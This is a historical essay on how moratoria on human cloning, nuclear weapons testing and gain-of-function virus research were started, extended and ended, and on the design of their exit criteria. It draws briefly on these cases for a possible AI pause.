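California enacted a five-year moratorium on cloning a human being in 1997. In 2002, shortly before it expired, the legislature made the ban on cloned children permanent and passed a separate law permitting stem cell research, including research with cloned embryos. The deadline had prompted legislators to decide again, and by then they could separate cloning to produce children, which almost everyone rejected, from cloning for research, which divided people.

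That second use had become important because scientists had learned in 1998 to grow human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. Cells from an embryo cloned from a patient might escape rejection by that patient's immune system, but collecting them destroys the embryo. The President's Council on Bioethics therefore considered cloning to produce children separately from cloning for biomedical research. All seventeen members who took a position wanted to ban cloning to produce children permanently. Seven would have permitted cloning for research with regulation, seven would have banned it, and only three preferred a moratorium. The seven who wanted a ban joined those three to form a majority of ten for a four-year moratorium. CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban* reported that the eighteenth member had missed most of the meetings and took no position.

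The majority argued that the country was too divided, and the benefits too uncertain, for a permanent decision. During the four years, scientists could use animals to test whether cloned embryos offered anything that adult stem cells did not, and the government could review all embryo research, much of which was unregulated. Supporters of the research would have to show why they needed cloned embryos, and opponents would have to make their case against embryo research in general. The majority also argued that a moratorium would show more respect for medical research than a ban, and that if the research later went ahead, nobody could complain that their views had been treated with contempt.

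Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist on the President's Council on Bioethics, called this reasoning "logically flawed". In her statement, which the Council printed with its report, she argued that scientists could get the missing information only by doing the experiments the moratorium would stop, because animal diseases differ from human ones. Daniel Foster, a physician, wanted to compare adult stem cells, cells from IVF embryos and cells from cloned embryos side by side. Janet Rowley, a geneticist, blamed the lack of knowledge on existing limits on federal funding. At the Council's *Fifth Meeting* (2002), she said that "why continued ignorance is a wise public policy escapes me". These members had a strong point about human disease, though animal experiments could still have shown whether cloning solved the rejection problem in principle.

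Blackburn also warned that making research wait for a new regulator could amount to a ban, because the regulator might never appear and opponents of the research would win through "administrative delay". The fate of the Ethics Advisory Board shows that this could happen. But the majority's moratorium would have lapsed by default, whether or not a regulator was ready, so her warning applies better to a pause that ends only when new rules exist.

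The more serious danger was that the moratorium would be renewed. Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian in the majority, wrote that a total ban was the "optimal policy" and that the moratorium would put it in place for four years. He openly hoped to use the time to persuade others to continue the ban indefinitely, and he declined to treat the pause as time for writing regulations. A researcher who knew that seven of the moratorium's ten supporters had first preferred a ban had good reason to expect a fight over renewal in the fourth year.

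Congress enacted neither the moratorium nor the minority's plan for regulated research. Nearly all its members wanted to outlaw cloning to produce children, and in 2001 the House had passed a ban on all human cloning. Progress Educational Trust's *US panel recommends therapeutic cloning moratorium* reported that two Senate bills had stalled, one to ban all cloning and the other to ban only cloning to produce children. Opponents of the research would not support a law that let scientists create and destroy embryos, and its supporters would not give up the research to get a ban on cloning to produce children.

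Each side cited the part of the Council's report that supported its position. Lawrence Journal-World's *Bush advisers reject permanent cloning ban* quotes Senator Edward Kennedy, who supported the research, on the advisers' rejection of an outright ban, and Senator Sam Brownback, who opposed it, on the value of a temporary one. Brownback had already admitted that he lacked the votes for a total ban and offered to accept a two-year ban. The White House still asked the Senate that year to ban all human cloning, according to Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002). Both sides could probably tolerate the stalemate, since private laboratories could still clone embryos but federal money remained unavailable.

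### Moral and safety grounds for a pause

Safety evidence cannot resolve the objection of people who hold that an embryo has the same moral status as any other human being, as Robert George and Alfonso Gómez-Lobo argued on the Council, because even a perfectly safe experiment would destroy the embryo. These disputes do not show that safety evidence can never end a pause that rests on a moral objection.

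Other moral objections depend partly on facts. Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer who supported the moratorium, thought that embryos deserved special respect but could imagine studies valuable enough to justify creating them. In her statement for the President's Council on Bioethics, she asked whether cloning was necessary to prevent rejection and whether scientists had alternatives. Evidence about need and benefit could have changed her mind, but proof that the work was safe would not have answered her questions. Mason's objection that transplants would lead to more abortions also depended on facts, until he treated a single such case as decisive.

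The proposals on cloned children show that the reasons for a halt affect how its backers propose to end it. NBAC had relied mainly on the physical danger to the child, which might diminish, so a sunset clause made sense. The Council accepted that argument but added objections about family relations and the manufacture of children, which would remain even if cloning became safe. It recommended a permanent ban, and the majority warned that accepting "a mere moratorium" might lose the best chance of getting one. When supporters of a pause give both kinds of reason, researchers cannot tell whether solving the safety problem will be enough to end the pause.

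A moral dispute can still end in a compromise over rules. The commission of 1974 and the panel of 1988 each produced one and won over people who had started far apart. Their effects differed because Congress had written into law in 1974 that the moratorium would last until the commission reported, whereas Windom's panel could only advise officials, who were free to ignore it. A writer for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, offers another explanation, which is that such panels often worked from moral premises that the administration they advised did not share, so their recommendations were of little use to it. If so, a government that plans to let experts end a moral pause needs to settle beforehand which moral questions it is asking them to decide.

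New research can also make a moral dispute less pressing. The Council's majority had hoped that scientists would find alternatives during the moratorium, which would have expired in 2006 if Congress had enacted it promptly. That year Shinya Yamanaka reported that he had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 his team and another did the same with human cells. The discovery left far fewer scientists with a reason to create embryos for research, although it did not settle whether doing so is wrong.

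## The nuclear test moratoria of 1958 and 1992

The American halts on embryo and fetal tissue research affected only people who depended on US government funding or lived under US law. A halt on nuclear tests had to hold between rival states, none of which could make the others comply. An AI pause agreed between the United States and China would face the same difficulty.

A nuclear weapons test is an experiment in which scientists explode a device to learn whether a design works, or how the blast affects radar, missiles and communications. In the White House's 1962 address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, President Kennedy described testing as "necessarily a part" of weapons research and said that a nation that stops testing cannot match the gains of one that continues.

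### The parallel halts of 1958

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, according to a history by the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents. People worldwide feared the radioactive fallout. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if the other powers kept testing.

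President Eisenhower doubted that the offer was sincere. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), he called it "peculiar" that the Soviet Union announced a halt just after a test series of unprecedented intensity and just before a planned American one. A government that has just finished its experiments gives up little by pausing, since its scientists have months of results to analyse.

That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to stop American testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless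 the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States would then extend the halt a year at a time, provided an inspection system was working and the powers were making progress on wider arms control.

The length of the halt immediately caused suspicion. Eisenhower's advisers had considered nine months, but Goodpaster, in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, noted that this would look like stopping "simply until we were ready to start another test series". Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected to twelve months for the same reason, saying that one year was "precisely the time required" to prepare the next series. Arkadev (1958) circulated his remarks at the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev wanted a permanent end to testing, negotiated in two or three weeks.

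Khrushchev had an interest in embarrassing the Americans, but his objection was sound. If a laboratory needs a year to prepare its next experiments, a one-year pause may not delay them at all.

All three powers rushed through more tests in September and October. The United States and Britain stopped when talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, but the Soviet Union kept testing. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower announced that the Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its halt "for the time being". The Soviet tests ended that month. All three governments were then observing a pause, although they had never agreed on a common text.

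### From one year to no date

In August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, as The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) reported. Eisenhower's one-year moratorium was due to end that autumn, and he extended it to 31 December. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, argued that the United States should then resume testing underground, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*.

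The Geneva talks had produced no treaty by December 1959. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested a compromise. Officials would privately continue the halt "on a week-to-week basis" while saying in public that they had no present intention of testing but reserved the right to test. On 29 December Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the moratorium would expire in two days. The United States would then be "free to resume" testing but would give notice first.

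The United States did not resume testing when its formal moratorium ended after fourteen months. The halt continued for another twenty months with no stated length and no criterion for ending it. Neither government wanted to be blamed for ending it. A *National Intelligence Estimate* warned that most foreign peoples would expect new American tests to lead to Soviet ones.

In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned most tests and placed a moratorium on small underground ones. They still had to settle how many inspections to allow and how long the moratorium would last. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a quick agreement disappeared.

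Military leaders on both sides wanted to test again. In July 1961 the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, a group of scientists advising Kennedy, found that none of the proposed American tests was urgent enough for a reasonable delay to matter. Brown, a senior Pentagon official, replied that underground testing should resume "as soon as it is politically expedient".

The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. It announced its decision on 30 August 1961 and exploded a bomb two days later. The State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that American officials learned of the announcement shortly beforehand through intelligence channels. The Soviet government blamed Western threats in the dispute over Berlin, according to press reports recounted in Realtime1960s' *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The CIA (1961) also judged that Berlin had "almost certainly played a major role".

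The Soviet Union then carried out more than forty tests in about two months, including one of 58 megatons. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in mid-September. He waited until the following April to test in the atmosphere. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of breaking its moratorium. In 1959 the Soviet Union had pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did. It had certainly broken that pledge with respect to the United States and Britain, since neither had tested. But France, which had made no promise to stop, had begun testing in the meantime. Because the governments had no shared text, they had never settled whether a French test released the Soviet Union from its promise.

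### Detection and secret preparation

Atmospheric explosions were fairly easy to detect from a distance, because they release radioactive material and sound waves that travel a long way. Underground explosions were harder to identify, because their tremors can resemble small earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. At first it sought about twenty visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three. Khrushchev, who thought inspectors would be spies, later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

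The Ad Hoc Panel could not say whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly since 1958. It judged that a few kiloton-range underground tests would very likely escape detection, and that three or four years of extensive cheating could give the Soviet Union the lead in nuclear weapons technology. No proof of a secret test emerged, but American officials could not rule one out. Their doubt gave opponents of the pause an argument that the Soviet Union could not answer without admitting inspectors.

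Preparations to resume testing did more damage to the 1958 moratorium than any secret test. In his 1962 address, Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had been preparing its new test series for many months while its diplomats negotiated in Geneva. None of the moratorium declarations had prohibited such preparations. In June 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, had also approved limited planning and purchasing for new tests, with instructions to involve as few people as possible. Each side could see its own preparations as a precaution and the other's as evidence of bad faith.

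According to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, Kennedy said in early 1962 that the United States would demand inspection for test preparations as well as tests. That would have been very difficult to arrange, because the Ad Hoc Panel had found that the suspicious activity seen in the Soviet Union was as consistent with ordinary technical work as with testing.

Kennedy said his administration had studied keeping the United States permanently ready to test and found it impossible, because "top-flight scientists" would not concentrate on an experiment that might never happen. He thought this was a greater problem for a free society, where scientists could choose other work. In 1958, a government working group had concluded, in findings the State Department later published, that the harm to the weapons laboratories would depend on how long a halt lasted and whether their staff believed it was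 permanent. The group expected that if they did, the best scientists would leave and the government would be less able to respond to a breach.

### The lesson of 1961 and the treaty of 1963

Kennedy told Americans that they now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In January 1963 he postponed some underground tests to help negotiations, but said in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that he would not again accept "an indefinite moratorium". The physicist Edward Teller went further, arguing that the possibility of secret underground tests made any comprehensive test ban unworkable.

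The episode supports Kennedy's second complaint better than his first. The pause had held for almost three years without inspectors, and the Soviet Union ended it openly. Inspectors checking suspicious tremors would not have stopped it from doing so, though they might have eased American fears in the meantime. A fixed term, a long notice period or limits on preparation would have addressed the failure more directly. Criticizing the pause as "uninspected" was still effective, because it reduced a complicated collapse to a simple rule for judging the next proposal.

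The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided the dispute over inspection by still allowing underground tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they had a fair chance of detecting violations from outside the testing country. The treaty had no expiry date, but a country could withdraw with three months' notice.

America's military chiefs had opposed a test ban, and their opposition could have sunk the treaty in the Senate. They set out their terms in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They would accept it only if successful Soviet cheating could not seriously upset the military balance and the United States could withdraw easily. They also asked for four safeguards:

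- a vigorous programme of underground tests;
- modern laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists;
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting violations.

Kennedy repeated these commitments in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Underground testing solved the problem he had described a year earlier, because it would give weapons scientists real experiments to work on and keep them available if the treaty failed. It also let the arms race continue, and the National Security Archive's historians conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine.

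Better detection did not guarantee a clear response to cheating either. In July 1963 the military chiefs had warned, in the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara*, that evidence of a violation would probably always be ambiguous unless the violation was flagrant. Even if the evidence convinced American officials, they would have to persuade others that the violation justified leaving the treaty.

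### The American law of 1992

The second moratorium also began with a Soviet announcement. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a halt to testing on 5 October 1991, and members of Congress responded with a bill to halt American tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed the bill, but Bush signed it as part of a spending law on 2 October 1992, nine days after the last American test.

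The law first halted testing for nine months. After that, as *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) explains, the government could carry out up to five tests a year for three years, for strictly limited purposes. The law banned all underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

Congress had therefore combined a short pause with a later halt that had no end date, and had given the weapons laboratories time for fifteen final tests in between. Unless another country tested, supporters of testing would need a new law to continue after 1996. In June 1996 two senators proposed an amendment to allow some tests after the cut-off, but the Senate set it aside by 53 votes to 45.

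President Clinton kept extending the initial halt, so the fifteen tests never took place. *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* (Medalia, 2006) lists the steps.

| Date | Decision | New end point |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Bush signs the law | Nine months later |
| July 1993 | Clinton announces an extension | September 1994, provided no other nation tests |
| March 1994 | Clinton extends it again | September 1995 |
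| January 1995 | Clinton extends it again | When a comprehensive test ban treaty takes effect, if countries sign one before 30 September 1996 |

Clinton accepted that tests could make American weapons somewhat safer and more reliable. But he thought they would ensure that other countries tested too and would undermine efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). China broke his condition by testing a bomb in October 1993, and he extended the moratorium anyway. France resumed testing in 1995 and stopped for good the following January, while China carried out what it called its last test in July 1996.

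The approaching American deadline coincided with a push to finish the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996, six days before the cut-off, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty was supposed to replace Clinton's moratorium when it took effect, which it never has. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications were missing in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

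India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan followed later that month, and North Korea did so in 2006. On the plain wording of the law, India's first test triggered the exception and lifted the prohibition. That wording was still in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* in June 2026, but for decades the halt has depended mainly on presidents choosing to continue it.

### Maintaining weapons without tests

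Presidents could make that choice because the weapons laboratories found other ways to check their bombs. In 1993 Clinton set up a programme called stockpile stewardship. Scientists inspect ageing weapons, model explosions on computers and carry out subcritical experiments, which put nuclear material under extreme pressure without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by August 2025. The heads of the laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces report every year on whether the weapons work.

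This gave the government a regular way to check whether it needed to test. In 1998 the energy and defence secretaries certified that the stockpile had no problem that required an underground test. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, said in 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to resume. The programme also kept weapons scientists employed on demanding work, which Kennedy had thought impossible during a halt.

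It was expensive, however. For 2026 the NNSA asked for $4.2 billion for the research and engineering part of its budget, which includes much of this work. It also left open whether new designs would need explosive tests. Some analysts expect officials to want to test new warheads, because the older ones went through such tests before the moratorium and the new ones would not have.

The balance of advantage had also shifted toward the United States. In 1962 Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in powerful, lightweight warheads. It had carried out 30 tests in the relevant range, compared with 20 by the United States. By 1992 the United States had conducted 1,054 tests of all kinds and led in computing. If every country resumed testing, Russia and China would probably learn more than the United States. The 1992 pause lasted partly because it suited the United States, the country most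 able to end it, and it required less trust than the 1958 pause.

Readiness to test declined, much as Kennedy had predicted. Clinton's policy was to remain able to resume testing within two to three years of a president's order. In 2002 government inspectors found even the three-year target "at risk", according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The Senate voted the next year for an eighteen-month target that the energy secretary could change, but the official goal in 2025 was still 24 to 36 months. The NNSA had not funded readiness as a separate programme since 2010. The long preparation time had an advantage for supporters of the moratorium, because a country that needs two years to prepare cannot easily surprise its rivals with a test.

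### Testing "on an equal basis"

In October 2025 President Trump told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy runs the testing programme, and that some people thought the order referred to missiles. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clarify the order. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) for Defense News agreed that a full American test would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up.

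The meaning of "equal basis" also depends on what rivals are doing, which is in dispute. The United States interprets the test ban as forbidding any explosion that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia conducted experiments above that limit. In 2026 American officials accused China of a secret explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020.

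The accusation against China involves a technique called decoupling, which NNSA (2026) describes in an announcement of 30 September. A device explodes inside a large underground chamber instead of in close contact with the rock, so a weaker shock reaches distant instruments and a large explosion looks like a small one. That day the agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting such tests. Detection has improved greatly since 1958, but the dispute is now about smaller and better-hidden explosions, and outsiders still find it hard to judge who is right.

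The governments also have fewer agreements to rely on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for Americans and Chinese to visit each other's nuclear sites. If China agreed, the visits could resolve some of the doubts that remain after monitoring with instruments.

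By late 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive tests. It was instead relying on a start-up's planned fusion facility in New Mexico to expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). Some people think such substitutes are not enough. In November Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, called for new nuclear tests to find out whether modern technology would survive an attack (Bolt 2026, Townhall).

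## The flu research pause of 2012 and the gain-of-function funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In January 2012 a group of virologists paused some of their own experiments so that others could discuss the risks, as recombinant DNA researchers had done in 1974. They expected the pause to be short. Less than three years later, the US government stopped funding a wider range of similar work. Both pauses concerned gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or enhanced abilities. Most such experiments are routine, but in the policy debate the phrase usually refers to those that could make a virus more transmissible or more harmful.

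### The two bird flu studies

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that by 2011 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it from infected birds, and it did not spread easily between people. Scientists feared that it might evolve to do so and cause a pandemic. Two teams investigated whether it could, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a mutated virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model how flu spreads among people. The US government had funded both teams, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

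Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press reacted with alarm. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both. The board could not forbid publication, but in December it recommended that the journals remove details that would help someone repeat the experiments to cause harm. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after they had been submitted.

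The board reversed its advice in March 2012. By then the research teams had presented more data and revised their papers (NSABB, 2012), and the board had found legal and logistical barriers to redaction. The board supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Both papers were in print by the end of June.

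### A sixty-day pause that lasted a year

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had announced their pause in January, during the dispute over publication. For 60 days they would do no research leading to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They maintained that the work was safe and important, but they acknowledged the "intense public debate" and wanted to allow time "to find the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" that the research had created.

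That aim was too vague to serve as an exit criterion, and 60 days was too short for governments to write new rules. The researchers extended the pause when it ran out. Later that year, Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre argued that it should end because the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". In January 2013, all the original signatories and one more scientist declared it over. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* gives its length as "more than 8 months", but a full year passed between the declarations that began and ended it.

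Laboratories that relied on US funding had to wait longer, because the government had not yet decided which H5N1 experiments it would fund. The NIH discussed a draft policy with flu researchers from several countries in December 2012 and issued the final version on 21 February 2013. The policy required officials above the funding agency to review any proposal likely to produce an H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Such a proposal had to meet seven criteria, including that the virus could arise through natural evolution and that no safer method could answer the same question. In August 2013 the health department extended the policy to H7N9, a bird flu virus that had begun to kill people in China.

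The scientists had tied the end of their pause to decisions by governments that had not promised to act quickly. They could have kept to 60 days only by resuming without new rules, which would have defeated the purpose of stopping. The pause did lead to a government procedure for approving American-funded work, which was in place by the time that work could resume. But the researchers who had waited for the procedure wrongly believed that it had settled the matter.

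### The laboratory accidents and the funding pause

Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that an accident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in June 2014 exposed as many as 75 staff to anthrax. A few weeks later, government employees found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. The CDC also disclosed that its staff had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with deadly H5N1. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that even leading government laboratories could lose track of dangerous microbes.

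Scientists drew opposite conclusions. In July a group calling itself the Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. It added that the risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately because research often has unexpected results.

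The U.S. Government (2014) announced its funding pause on 17 October 2014. The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. Federal agencies would not release new funding for any project that could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. Scientists could still study naturally occurring viruses unless their tests were likely to have the same effect. The government also encouraged researchers with existing federal grants or other funders to voluntarily stop work that fell under the pause.

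This scope was wider than that of the 2012 pause. It included every influenza virus, even mild seasonal strains, and experiments that made a virus more harmful without making it spread more easily. In a list of frequently asked questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that computer modelling and work on isolated genes fell outside the pause, that agencies had stopped relevant work under government contracts, and that the pause was voluntary for research under existing grants. However, NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) stated that the agency would provide neither new nor continuation funding, so a laboratory that carried on would lose its support when the next instalment was due.

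The pause would last until the federal government adopted a new policy through a "robust and broad deliberative process". Officials estimated that their advisers would need six months and that writing the policy would take another three. They aimed to finish in less than a year but set no date on which funding would resume if they failed, so the halt would continue by default. Similarly, the suspension under a 2025 executive order ends once new review mechanisms exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

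The one-year estimate reassured at least one opponent of the pause. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, complained that people did not fully understand what the government still allowed. But in KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), he also said that officials had described "a time-restricted process" and that researchers at least knew it was "not open-ended". The pause was, however, open-ended by its own terms. Kawaoka was less trusting. The government had approved more of his H5N1 experiments under the rules that followed the first pause, and now he had to stop them. "I do not know what else is needed," he wrote, adding that researchers would never satisfy critics who wanted zero risk.

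### How many projects stopped

The announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure what to do, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Some received what they called "cease-and-desist" letters from the NIH. Five days after the pause began, Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the NSABB that her letter required her to stop projects that included monitoring circulating flu viruses. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most of this research, wanted to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments. She doubted that it was wise to stop while MERS was spreading in the Middle East.

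Officials corrected the first of these problems quickly. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) show that by late November the NIH had sent letters explaining that routine surveillance was not part of the pause. The board voted 20–1 for a statement urging the government to clarify the pause's scope and grant exceptions quickly. At the same meeting Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher, pointed out that the pause affected only a few laboratories, but severely.

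The head of a funding agency could grant an exemption by stating in writing that research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". At NIH, a scientist's request went from a programme officer through an internal committee to the director, who consulted the health department. In November Dennis Dixon, a branch chief at NIAID, told the NSABB that the only exceptions he knew of concerned public health, such as animal models of MERS and SARS for developing treatments. Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa told BuzzFeed News that in January 2015 he received an exemption for such work on MERS (*The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*). The most disputed flu experiments, which altered bird flu viruses to learn how they might infect people more easily, remained on hold.

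Published counts of the stopped projects differ, mainly because officials counted at different times. In November 2014 the NIH had identified 18 projects that might fall within the pause and was still checking the details with the scientists. In December 2017 Francis Collins, the NIH director, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them had later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The later count of 21 is therefore the better total, and 11 of those projects never received an exemption.

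These scientists did not necessarily lose their grants. NIH officials could redirect a project to experiments outside the pause, and did so in at least two cases. But the pause also stopped uncounted work. In May 2016 Ryan Ritterson, an analyst at the consulting company Gryphon Scientific, told the NSABB that many researchers had given up experiments because they feared the pause might apply to them (NSABB, *Meeting Summary*, 2016). He offered no figures, but his company had just studied this research for the government.

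Agencies also decided for themselves which of their projects the pause covered. An internal CDC board decided that the agency's own projects on vaccines and drug resistance fell outside it. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and opponent of gain-of-function research, questioned that decision at the November meeting. The Department of Agriculture also exempted its bird flu research, because the work used poultry and typically did not put the viruses into mammals. The NIH decided that the pause did not apply to a grant that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan, and this became a political dispute after 2020. Each decision may have been correct, but the officials making it had an interest in letting the work continue, and outsiders could not easily check their reasons.

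The exemptions seem reasonably well chosen. The government released research for which scientists could name an immediate medical need and kept the most contested experiments on hold. Because of the exemptions, by the end of the pause it was withholding money from only about half of the projects it had stopped.

### From the risk study to the new policy

The deliberations fell behind schedule early. The government first asked the NSABB to advise on how to study the risks and benefits, and the board approved its plan for that study on 5 May 2015 (NSABB, 2015). By then the pause had lasted more than six months, and under the original estimate the advisers should already have delivered their final recommendations.

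| Step | Plan in October 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The NSABB delivers its recommendations | After six months | May 2016, after 19 months |
| The government adopts a policy | Three months later | White House guidance in January 2017, after almost 27 months; health department framework in December 2017, after 38 months |
| The pause ends | In less than a year | 19 December 2017, for the health department only |

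The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific to carry out the study, which took eight months and filled about 1,000 pages. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explains that his team compared the risk of working with an altered virus to that of working with the natural one. The team examined laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse, and considered the benefits separately. The NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, which Selgelid (2016) published as *Gain-of-Function Research*.

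Gryphon found that only some kinds of alteration substantially raised the risk of accidents, by a factor of five to ten or more. One was making a bird flu virus or a coronavirus more transmissible among mammals, if the change also made it more transmissible among people. A working group of the board judged that neither adapting human viruses to animals to model disease nor the usual work on growing vaccine strains carried significant risk. This supported the complaint that the pause had covered too much, since efforts to adapt MERS to mice were among the first projects it stopped.

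In NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the working group praised Gryphon's study but described serious limits in it. Gryphon could not reliably estimate how likely an accident with a natural virus was to cause a pandemic, so it could report only relative risks, which are hard to interpret. A tenfold increase in risk can matter far less than a doubling if the original chance is much smaller. Making a virus ten times as dangerous raises a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster to one in 100 million, while doubling a one-in-a-thousand chance raises it to one in 500.

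For pandemic flu, Gryphon compared altered viruses with the natural 1918 strain and found that no alteration increased the risk greatly. The working group pointed out that the 1918 virus was already so dangerous that scientists could hardly make it much worse, and that comparison with a milder strain might have produced a different result. Gryphon did not quantify the benefits or estimate how likely they were, so nobody could weigh them directly against the risks.

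Scientists for Science had predicted that this kind of analysis would be difficult, and the Cambridge Working Group did not get the quantitative answer it wanted. The pause might have continued indefinitely if ending it had required a study showing that the benefits exceeded the risks. Instead, it required a new policy, which the government could adopt while the scientific question remained open. The scientists at Asilomar had resumed work on much the same basis.

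The board met on 24 May 2016 to complete its report. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed more oversight, but that existing rules did not cover all of it. An experiment belonged to this subset if it was likely to produce a virus that was highly transmissible, able to spread uncontrollably among people, and likely to cause serious illness or death. The board accepted that some studies should not go ahead at all, but it preferred general principles to a list of forbidden experiments. It also wanted the government to consider ways to oversee privately funded research.

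Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein, who coordinated the White House's work on the policy in 2016, answers that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on prediction, since it would make no sense to finish a project to find out whether it should have started.

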